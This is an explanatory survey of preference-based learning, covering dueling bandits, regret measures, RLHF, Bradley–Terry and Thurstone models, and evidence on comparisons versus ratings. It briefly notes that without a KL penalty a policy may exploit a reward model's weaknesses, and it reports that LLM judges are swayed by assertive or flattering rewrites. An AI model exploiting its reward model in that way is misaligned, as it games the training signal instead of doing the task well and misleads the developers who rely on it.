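# Learning rewards and policies from pairwise preferences: preference models, dueling bandits and their statistical guarantees

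## The problem of learning from comparisons

Preference-based learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what people want from their choices between options, rather than from numeric scores or worked examples. Researchers have used it to tune search engines, to train simulated robots and, most visibly, to train the language models behind chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical example from PRISM, a collection of human judgments on the answers of several language models. When a person asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer.

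Now suppose two raters have to score those answers from 0 to 1. One gives Zuma 0.2 and Ramaphosa 0.3, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. They agree that Ramaphosa is the better answer but disagree about how much better.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) uses the same four scores, 0.2 and 0.3 from one rater and 0.1 and 0.9 from another, to illustrate a general model. An item has a true value $v$, and rater $j$ reports $f_j(v)$, where $f_j$ is private to the rater and can be any strictly increasing function. A learner that took the scores at face value would conclude that the gap between the two answers is eight times wider for the second rater than for the first. Correcting for leniency doesn't help much, since subtracting 0.1 from the first rater's scores leaves 0.1 and 0.2, against the second rater's 0.1 and 0.9. Rescaling as well makes the scores for these two answers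 match, but the functions need not be linear, so the scores for a third answer may still disagree. If each rater sees only one answer, even the order can be wrong. When a lenient rater who never goes below 0.6 scores the worse answer and a harsh rater who never goes above 0.4 scores the better one, the worse answer always gets the higher score. Asking a rater to compare two answers avoids these problems, because a strictly increasing function preserves the order of their values.

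(Scores on unknown scales still hold a little information. If chance decides which rater gets which item, Wang and Shah proved, a randomised rule that leans towards the higher score, and leans harder the bigger the gap, beats a coin flip whatever the two scales are. The edge can be tiny, and no deterministic rule can guarantee one.)

A *calibrated rating* is a score that means the same thing across raters, sessions and items. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) use "calibrated" in this sense when they contrast preferences with "calibrated numeric rewards" in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*. Statisticians also call predictions calibrated, in a largely unrelated sense. A *calibrated probability* is a predicted preference probability that matches the observed frequency. For example, among all the pairs where a model gives the first option a 70% chance, people pick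 the first option about 70% of the time. A model can have calibrated probabilities even if none of its raters gave calibrated ratings. Such a model can still be useless. If a coin flip decides which option goes first, a model that always predicts 50% has perfectly calibrated probabilities but cannot tell any two options apart.

### One bit per round

In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$, the learner picks two options, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and shows them to a person. The person answers with one bit, which identifies the preferred option, and the learner then updates its estimates. Each such query is called a *comparison*, or *duel*.

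People do not always give the same answer to the same pair, so the theory gives each pair a *preference probability* $P(a \succ b)$, the chance that $a$ wins. For $K$ options these numbers fill a $K \times K$ table, the *preference matrix*, and half of the table determines the rest because $P(b \succ a) = 1 - P(a \succ b)$. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) sets out the usual assumptions that the probabilities never change and that each answer is independent of the others. Neither assumption fits real annotators well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that preferences can shift while someone labels a long run of examples, even though the usual reward models treat those labels as independent.

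Each duel gives the learner at most one bit of information, so finding the better of two options can take many duels. Suppose the learner estimates $P(a \succ b)$ by the fraction of duels that $a$ has won. If the better option wins with probability 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far such a fraction strays from the true probability) shows that about 185 duels are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. If it wins with probability 0.51, the number rises to about 18,400, because the number of duels grows as the inverse square of the distance between the win probability and one half. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, so testing each pair separately is impractical.

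Most of the theory therefore assumes some structure that makes the result of a duel between $a$ and $b$ informative about other pairs. The most common structure combines a *latent reward*, an unobserved number $r(a)$ for each option $a$, with a *link function* that turns a reward difference into a preference probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, the log-odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ equal $r(a) - r(b)$.

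### Bandits, and regret without rewards

Deciding which pair to show next is a *bandit* problem. In the ordinary multi-armed bandit, a learner faces $K$ options, tries one per round and sees a noisy numeric reward for it. The learner has to balance exploring options whose rewards are uncertain against exploiting the one that has done best so far. *Regret* is the total shortfall of the options played against the best one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero, which is why researchers so often try to prove that regret is "sublinear".

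*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) named the comparison version of the problem and proved a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$ for it. At that rate, cutting the average shortfall tenfold takes ten thousand times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many at a rate of $\sqrt{T}$.

In a dueling bandit the learner never sees a reward, so its shortfall has to be measured in preference probabilities. Let $a^*$ be the best option, assuming there is one, which there may not be if preferences run in cycles. Any other option $a$ has a gap of $P(a^* \succ a) - 1/2$. Suppose a round compares an option with gap 0.1 to one with gap 0.3. Busa-Fekete and colleagues count the average, 0.2, as the shortfall for that round, while Yue and Joachims count the sum, 0.4. Under either definition, the shortfall is zero only when the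 best option is compared with itself, and that comparison yields no information.

Other papers count only the smaller gap, 0.1, and call it "weak" regret. This measure is more lenient, since a learner can keep its favourite in one slot and explore with the other without adding to its regret. Papers use these names inconsistently. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, define "strong" regret as the sum of the two gaps, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues define it as the larger gap. Pavlovic and colleagues call the average "weak" regret.

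Where a latent reward exists, one can also measure regret in reward units, as $r(a^*)$ minus the average reward of the two options. The two measures diverge when the options are very bad. Because a preference probability cannot exceed 1, preference-based regret is at most 1/2 per round on average, whereas regret in reward units keeps growing as the options get worse.

### From single choices to trajectories

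The right choice often depends on the situation. The learner may see a *context* $x$, such as a user's question, before choosing. It then needs a *policy* $\pi(a \mid x)$, which gives the probability of choosing each option $a$ in context $x$. In a contextual bandit, the learner's choices do not affect later contexts, whereas in a *Markov decision process* (MDP) they can affect later states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ of an MDP yields a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which depends only on the current state and action.

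Lambert's small example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room supplies the transitions. Running a policy for $H$ steps produces a *trajectory* $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, with probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\prod_{h=2}^{H} p(s_h \mid s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})\,\pi(a_h \mid s_h),$$

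where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The expected total reward over such trajectories is the policy's *value*, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy of high value.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm receives a reward at every step, but in the preferential version described by Pavlovic and colleagues, the learner never observes the rewards. It runs two policies from the same starting state, for $H$ steps each, and gets one bit indicating which trajectory the person prefers. The probability of that answer depends on the difference between the two total latent rewards. The learner therefore gets a single bit from $2H$ steps of experience, and that bit doesn't identify which step made the difference.

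When $H = 1$ and there is only one state, a policy is just a choice of option (possibly a random one), the total reward is the single number $r(a)$, and the round is a duel. The dueling bandit is therefore the one-step case of preferential reinforcement learning. Impossibility results for duels carry over to the general trajectory problem, but an algorithm that works for duels may well fail when $H > 1$.

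### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Language models mostly fall in between, with one step but many starting states. The prompt is the context, the complete answer is the action, and in the standard setup the answer has no influence on which prompt comes next. (A conversation of several turns breaks this picture and needs $H > 1$.) Training starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. This model usually serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then goes as follows:

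1. Collect comparisons: people see two answers to the same prompt and pick one.
2. Fit a reward model $\hat r(x,a)$ to those choices, so that differences in $\hat r$ predict which answer wins. The reward model is often itself a pretrained language model, with a new output layer that returns a single number.
3. Optimise the policy, so that its answers score well under $\hat r$ without straying too far from the reference policy.

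(Liu and colleagues and Lambert also count three stages, but they start with the imitation stage and fold collecting and fitting into one.) The last step has a precise form, the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, \hat r(x,a) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

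Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when $\pi$ favours answers that the reference policy would almost never give. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

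We accept this drawback of the penalty because $\hat r$ is only an estimate. It is based on the answers people compared, and far from those it can be wrong in ways that nobody has checked. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may drift away and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

The objective has an exact solution, $\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the policy favor high-reward answers more strongly. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy gives the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and practically always at $\beta = 0.1$. Comparisons only determine differences in reward, but this doesn't make the policy ambiguous. Adding the same constant to $\hat r$ for every answer to a prompt leaves the policy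 unchanged, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

Developers can't sum over all possible answers, so they approach the optimum with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization, which restricts how far each update moves the policy. Direct preference optimization, a later alternative, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

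### Where the pieces came from

People have been deriving scales from pairwise judgments for about a century. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered things like handwriting samples, where a judge can say which is better but cannot measure the quality directly. Thurstone observed that the same judge decides the same pair differently on different occasions. This inconsistency makes measurement possible, because the more lopsided the proportion of judgments, the further apart the two samples are on the scale. In the simplest version of the law, a sample that wins 76% of the time is about one unit above the other. The zero point is arbitrary, and the unit is the spread of the judge's impressions of a sample.

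The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry arrived at it again in a 1952 paper on the design of experiments, cited in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley–Terry model*, and the model now carries their names. In his survey in *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley listed food technology, marketing research and sports as the most notable applications of paired comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several independent arguments that lead to the same formula.

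Yue and Joachims had the learner choose which pairs to compare. Their application was web search, where clicks are a poor absolute score because people tend to click on higher-ranked results regardless of relevance. But if a search engine mixes the results of two ranking functions into one list, the clicks show which function the user prefers. Because the algorithm learns from live users, every bad ranking it tries gives someone worse results, so Yue and Joachims were interested in regret. In work done at the same time, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied a finite set of options. They had in mind anything whose reward has no natural scale, such as the taste of food.

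Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, then scaled learning from comparisons up to neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare, in which case the pair was left out of the data. One network learned a reward from these choices while another trained on that reward as it changed. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average query, and feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for most of the tasks. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. Work on language models followed from 2019, and ChatGPT made the method famous.

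### What a guarantee can promise

The backflip is evidence that the method can work, but we can't predict from it how many comparisons the next task will need or when the method will fail. A theorem can establish both under assumptions, and it guarantees an accurate reward, a good final policy, or low regret during learning.

A learned reward $\hat r$ is accurate if it is close to $r$, up to the constant that comparisons cannot determine. Its error may be small on average over the kind of options people compared but large for one rare answer, and maximising $\hat r$ can select that answer.

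Guarantees for the final policy typically give a number of comparisons (the *sample complexity*) after which the policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This does not require an accurate reward everywhere. To find the best of a hundred options, a learner does not need to know whether the sixtieth-best beats the sixty-first. Sample complexity counts every comparison equally, however bad the options in it.

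Regret measures how much worse the options shown during learning were than the best one. A learner can search for the best option and then play it against itself for the remaining rounds, so a bound on the length of the search also bounds the regret. But that bound can be very loose. Suppose the option that wins with probability 0.51 is the best one. Telling it from its rival took about 18,400 duels, but each duel adds only 0.005 to the average regret, for a total of about 92, while the bound would allow 9,200. Near-ties are therefore expensive for a team that pays annotators by the pair, but matter little to a search engine whose users would hardly notice the difference.

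## When comparisons carry more information than ratings

Comparisons can carry more information than ratings when different people rated the two answers, or when people compare answers without first scoring each one. Often both are true. If the same person rated both answers and compares them by scoring each one, the ratings are at least as informative, because they show which answer scored higher and a rating from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, while a comparison can take only two.

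Suppose rater $j$ reports $f_j(r(a)) + \varepsilon$ for option $a$, where $f_j$ is the private rating scale described earlier and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. A harsh rater has $f_1(r) = 0.4r$, a lenient one has $f_2(r) = 0.6 + 0.4r$, and two answers have rewards 0.8 and 0.5. If both raters score both answers equally often, the average scores approach 0.62 and 0.50, which is the right order. A balanced design like this preserves the order in the limit because an average of increasing functions is increasing. But if the harsh rater supplies 70% of the better answer's scores and 30% of the worse one's, the averages approach 0.50 and 0.62. More ratings reduce the noise but not this error, so the learner becomes more confident in the wrong order.

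When one rater compares the two answers, the leniency cancels. If the noise on each answer comes independently from the same bell curve, the better answer wins more than half the time for every rater, and so for any mixture of raters. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, both of these raters pick the better answer 80% of the time. A third rater who uses half as much of the scale, with $f_3(r) = 0.2r$, picks it only 66% of the time. So comparisons preserve the order of the answers but not the strength of the preference, and if a learner infers strength from win rates, its estimates still depend on how much of the scale each rater uses.

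Even when raters' scales are simple enough to correct, estimating each rater's leniency and spread takes many scores from that rater. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

### What miscalibrated scores still reveal

Discarding the numbers also loses information. Wang and Shah's randomised rule extracts some information from them even when each rater sees only one item. Suppose a strict rater has $f_1(x) = x$, a generous rater has $f_2(x) = x + 1$, and a coin decides which of them scores which of two items worth 0.8 and 0.5. If the strict rater gets the better item, that item scores 0.8 and the worse one scores 1.5. If the generous rater gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.5. Always picking the higher score is therefore right half the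 time, no better than guessing.

However, the real difference of 0.3 partly cancels the bias when the scores are misleading, leaving a gap of 0.7, and adds to it when they are truthful, giving a gap of 1.3. The rule picks the higher-scoring item with probability $\tfrac12(1 + w(g))$, where $g$ is the gap and $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values in $[0, 1)$. With $w(g) = g/(1+g)$, the rule is right with probability 0.29 when the scores are misleading and 0.78 when they are truthful, or 0.54 overall.

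This works for any two increasing functions. If $x_1 > x_2$, the better item's leads under the two assignments add up to

$$[f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2)] + [f_2(x_1) - f_1(x_2)] = [f_1(x_1) - f_1(x_2)] + [f_2(x_1) - f_2(x_2)] > 0.$$

So if one lead is negative, the other is positive and larger. The rule has to be random. Always favoring the higher score fails in the example above, and a rule that favors the lower score for some pair of scores does no better than chance when both raters use the same scale and it produces exactly those scores.

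Collecting more scores and averaging them does not help either. Wang and Shah consider any even number of raters, split randomly and equally between two items, where one rater's upward bias exceeds everyone else's combined. The item assigned to that rater always gets the higher mean, so comparing means identifies the better item no more reliably than a coin flip. The median also fails in their counterexample.

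I don't think this shows that scores are better than comparisons, though. In the two-item case neither rater compared the items, so the scores only had to beat a coin flip. A single noiseless comparison by either rater would have given the correct order. The theorem on longer lists is a fairer test, because each rater scores a random pair of items and so also orders them. These orderings leave some neighbouring items unranked, and applying the rule to those neighbours gives a better chance of recovering the whole ranking than any method that uses only the orderings. Keeping only the order therefore loses information when scores are already available, but that is not a reason to collect scores in the first place. The rule's protection against miscalibration also reduces accuracy if the raters turn out to be calibrated. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated raters, the rule made only about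 a quarter fewer errors than a coin flip, whereas picking the higher score would have made none.

### When everyone shares the same bias

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, tried to explain why comparisons do so well in practice. They assume the learner has a fixed dataset of $n$ judgments. A rating of an action with reward $r$ is $h(r, \varepsilon)$, with a mean $\bar h(r)$ that increases in $r$. All ratings share the same $h$, so the model does not include disagreement between raters. In their main example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\bar h(r) = r^2$, which shrinks the gaps at the bottom of the scale. Rewards of 0 and 0.1, for instance, become average ratings of 0 and 0.01.

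The learner averages the ratings of each action, subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with few ratings, and picks the action with the highest result. Even if the data cover all actions evenly, the learner's shortfall against the best policy can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$. The average rating is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, and an error of that size in $r^2$ can correspond to an error of $n^{-1/4}$ in $r$. When the data cover the actions less evenly, the shortfall in some problems never drops below a constant. This happens because Ji and colleagues allow noise with heavier tails than a bell curve, so a bad action with few ratings can by chance have an average too high for a penalty based on the variance alone to offset. A learner that knew the whole noise distribution could set a large enough penalty and would converge.

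The guarantee for comparisons assumes that they follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards and no bias. A policy learned by a cautious version of maximum likelihood then has a shortfall of at most order $1/\sqrt n$, provided the data cover the best policy's actions. But the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of context-action pairs. With ten contexts, ten actions and rewards up to 1, this factor is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees little for a dataset of ordinary size, despite its better rate.

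Ji and colleagues then put the same bias into the comparisons, so that choices depend on $\bar h(r)$ instead of $r$, and the advantage disappears. For two actions with average ratings between 0 and 1, and additive noise of variance $v$ on each rating, they prove that

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < \frac{v}{4},$$

where $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better action. Ratings therefore need fewer samples unless the noise has a standard deviation of more than 2, twice the length of the scale. To see how much the bias matters, consider rewards of 0 and 0.1 again. Without the bias, the better action wins 52.5% of comparisons. With it, the figure is 50.25%, and telling the actions apart takes about a hundred times as many duels.

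The advantage of comparisons therefore depends mostly on the assumption that people are unbiased when they compare. Ji and colleagues argue that the practical success of comparisons makes this assumption believable, but comparisons could also succeed because they are quicker or less noisy. The assumption is more plausible for leniency, which cancels within a pair, than for a distortion like $r^2$, which does not.

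### People using both formats

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Workers who estimated distances between cities put them in the wrong order 46% of the time, against 17% for workers who compared them directly. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. Direct comparison took less time and had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. The difference was small for advertising taglines (31% against 29%), where the only measure of error was disagreement between workers. The workers who compared items evidently didn't do so by first scoring each one in their heads.

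More recent studies have asked the same experts to make both comparisons and ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as brush technique and composition. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The difference remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments, since the experts had made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings.

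The gain was much smaller for professional translators. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three people judge each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of the two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

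| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Which is better | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but barely improved agreement. Marking errors with both translations in view improved agreement more. This suggests that part of the benefit of comparisons comes from seeing both options together, which doesn't require reducing the answer to a single choice.

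Song and colleagues deliberately chose translation systems of similar quality, which makes agreement hard. In contrast, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports 95% agreement between annotators who compared how well captions fitted their images, partly because many comparisons were between items far apart in quality. A high agreement rate for comparisons is therefore weak evidence for preferring them to ratings unless the same raters also scored the same items.

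### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model in place of the human rater, and the evidence against comparisons is stronger in that setting. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge either scored answers from 1 to 7 or chose between two answers, which it saw in both orders. They recorded which answer the judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The preference reversed in about 35% of cases under comparison and 9% under scoring, and all four judges reversed more often under comparison.

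These open-ended answers had no verified ranking, so a flip wasn't necessarily a mistake. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will also rarely flip. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with formatting instructions that a program could check. When both answers followed every instruction, the scores tied 85–93% of the time, but the judges called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, even though they were allowed to. When one answer broke an instruction or two but sounded assertive, the two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing answers, while their accuracy under scoring hardly changed. Insensitivity alone therefore doesn't explain why the scores were more stable. The experiment had no human raters, however, so it doesn't show whether people are also easier to distract when they compare.

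Stronger LLM judges may be more accurate when they compare answers than when they score them separately. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o picked the right answer 90.5% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark when it ranked pairs, and 88.0% when it scored answers separately. Smaller judges often did better with separate scores. The method of reading scores matters about as much as the format, since using GPT-4o's most likely score instead of averaging over all its possible scores lowered its accuracy from 88.0% to 84.0%.

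Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, reached a conclusion more favourable to comparisons by measuring reliability. Anand estimated how reliably a single judge could rank AI systems given unlimited questions, where 1 means that the choice of judge makes no difference. On the benchmark MT-Bench, this reliability was 0.986 for comparisons and either 0.600 or 0.798 for scores, depending on which judges were in the pool. This is compatible with the finding of Tripathi and colleagues, because judges that all favour confident prose will agree with one another. Comparisons also had an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders balances that out, but Tripathi and colleagues did so and their judges still favoured assertive answers.

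### Choosing a format

If raters have no consistent bias, the choice between scores and comparisons depends on noise. Shah and colleagues compared the best achievable error under Gaussian noise, for $K$ items and $n$ judgments spread evenly. The expected squared error per item is $K v_{\text{rate}}/n$ with scores and $c\,K v_{\text{comp}}/n$ with comparisons, where $v_{\text{rate}}$ and $v_{\text{comp}}$ are the noise variances and $c$ depends on how widely the rewards spread relative to the noise. Since $K/n$ appears in both, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the choice depends on the noise levels and the range of rewards, and not on the number of items or the labelling budget. However, the theory bounds $c$ only loosely. When the largest reward equals the standard deviation of the comparison noise, the 2014 bounds place $c$ between about 0.00002 and 10,000. Shah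 and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

Comparisons have the clearest advantage over ratings when many raters each see a few items and nobody can align their rating scales. Ratings are more attractive when every rater scores every item, when training has given the raters a common scale, or when the judge is a model that style can influence.

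Ratings also have an advantage when the strength of a preference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe one model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that improves the style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more useful. They prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each pair can always find the best model. The theorem assumes that each pair has a fixed winner, so it doesn't rule out inferring strength from how often an answer wins. But a medical correction and a spelling correction might both win nearly every time, and most datasets contain only one comparison per pair.

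Their remedy is to keep the pair and also ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. An annotator's leniency still cancels out, and annotators reported that the extra question added only 6–10% to their time. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, though testing on amounts favours the model trained on them. Zhao and colleagues combined the formats differently, taking the order from comparisons and setting the scale with paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed. Without those paintings as anchors, the average difference between two methods of turning the comparisons into 1–5 scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

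## How a hidden reward becomes a choice probability

To infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how often it wins, a learner needs a formula that links rewards to choices. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model. It can be derived from a rule about consistent choice, without involving noise, or from the assumption that people's impressions of quality are noisy.

### Luce's choice axiom

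In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that removing options from a menu should leave the relative chances of the others unchanged. If a diner orders soup half the time, and salad and pasta a quarter of the time each, then on a day without pasta the diner should order soup two thirds of the time. Write $P(a \mid S)$ for the chance that a person picks $a$ from the set $S$, and $T$ for the set of all options. Luce's *choice axiom* is

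$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{P(a \mid T)}{\sum_{c \in S} P(c \mid T)}.$$

The derivation in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* takes only a few lines. Give each option the weight $w(a) = P(a \mid T)$ and apply the axiom to a set of two options. Then define the reward as the logarithm of the weight, $r(a) = \log w(a)$, which works as long as every option has some chance of winning:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{w(a)}{w(a) + w(b)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

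The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

### Noisy impressions

In Thurstone's model, each time a person looks at option $a$, they form an impression $u(a) = r(a) + \varepsilon_a$, where $\varepsilon_a$ is random noise, and they pick the option with the higher impression. Economists call this a random utility model. Option $a$ beats option $b$ when $\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a$ is smaller than $r(a) - r(b)$, so the distribution of the noise determines the link function.

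Thurstone assumed Gaussian noise. If each impression has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two noise terms is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Therefore

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

The Bradley–Terry model follows instead if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose chance of falling below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. With $w(a) = e^{r(a)}$, the chance that $u(a)$ falls below $x$ is $\exp(-w(a)e^{-x})$. To get the probability that $a$ wins, take the density of $u(a)$ at each $x$, multiply it by the chance that $u(b)$ is lower, and integrate:

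$$P(a \succ b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(a)\,e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-(w(a) + w(b))\,e^{-x}\big)\,dx = \frac{w(a)}{w(a) + w(b)}.$$

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* recounts a 1967 argument for why the noise might have this shape, which assumes that an impression results from many small stimuli. If a person averages the stimuli, the noise is approximately Gaussian. If the person responds only to the strongest one, the noise is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimuli. In practice, models fitted with the two kinds of noise are usually very similar.

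Both are cases of the general form

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)),$$

where $\sigma$ is increasing and $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. A third case, popular in proofs, is the linear link $\sigma(z) = (1 + z)/2$, which makes sense only for reward differences between $-1$ and $1$. It corresponds to a noise difference that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Under this link, $P(a \succ b) - 1/2$ is exactly half the reward difference, so regret in preference probabilities and regret in reward units differ only by a factor of two.

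### An example with three options

Suppose options $a$, $b$ and $c$ have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $a$ beats $b$ with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, $b$ beats $c$ with the same probability, and $a$ beats $c$ with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The odds are $e = 2.72$ to 1 for each neighbouring pair, and they multiply to give $e^2 = 7.39$ to 1 for $a$ against $c$.

If we rescale the other two links so that neighbours also win 73.1% of the time, Thurstone's model gives $a$ an 89.1% chance against $c$, and the linear link gives 96.2%. The logistic and Gaussian links differ by only one percentage point here, but the ratio between their probabilities that the worse option wins grows with the reward gap. When the rewards differ by 5, the worse option wins about one duel in 150 under Bradley–Terry and about one in 970 under Thurstone's model. A learner would need thousands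 of such duels to detect the difference.

If a person judges the three pairs separately, with fresh noise each time, the answers form a cycle about 13% of the time. An occasional cycle in someone's answers is therefore no evidence against a latent reward, although a cycle in the underlying probabilities would be.

### What choices reveal about the reward

When the learner knows the link and the exact preference probabilities, it can run the formula backwards. If $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, then

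$$r(a) - r(b) = \sigma^{-1}\big(P(a \succ b)\big),$$

which for Bradley–Terry is just the log-odds. The learner doesn't need every pair. In the example, the probabilities for $a$ against $b$ and $b$ against $c$ give differences of 1 and 1, so $r(a) - r(c)$ must be 2. A chain of compared pairs is enough to connect any two options.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The choices therefore show that $a$ is better than $c$, but not whether either is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises this as a practical problem, because developers can't easily set a score above which an answer is acceptable. The problem is worse with many prompts, because if people only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt's rewards can be shifted by a different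 constant. The choices alone then don't show whether an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous if the noise level is unknown. With noise level $s$, the probability becomes $\sigma((r(a) - r(b))/s)$, so rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with $s = 10$ give the same probabilities as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with $s = 1$. The usual convention is $s = 1$, which makes the noise level the unit of reward. A fitted gap of 1 could therefore reflect a small difference judged by careful annotators or a large difference judged by careless ones.

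This matters in RLHF because the optimal policy depends on $\hat r/\beta$. In the earlier example of two answers whose rewards differ by 1, the policy gave the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$. If the annotators are twice as noisy, the fitted gap shrinks to 0.5 and the policy gives the better answer only 62% of the time at the same $\beta$, although the answers haven't changed.

The learner needs some noise in people's choices to recover the sizes of reward gaps. If people always chose the option with the higher reward, every choice probability would be 0 or 1, and the learner could recover only the order of the rewards. Large gaps cause nearly the same problem because the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 5 gives the better option a 99.3% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%.

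### Rankings and ties

Luce's axiom also covers choices from larger sets, and applying it repeatedly gives a model of rankings. A person picks the best of $K$ options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking $a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K$ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(a_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(a_j)}}.$$

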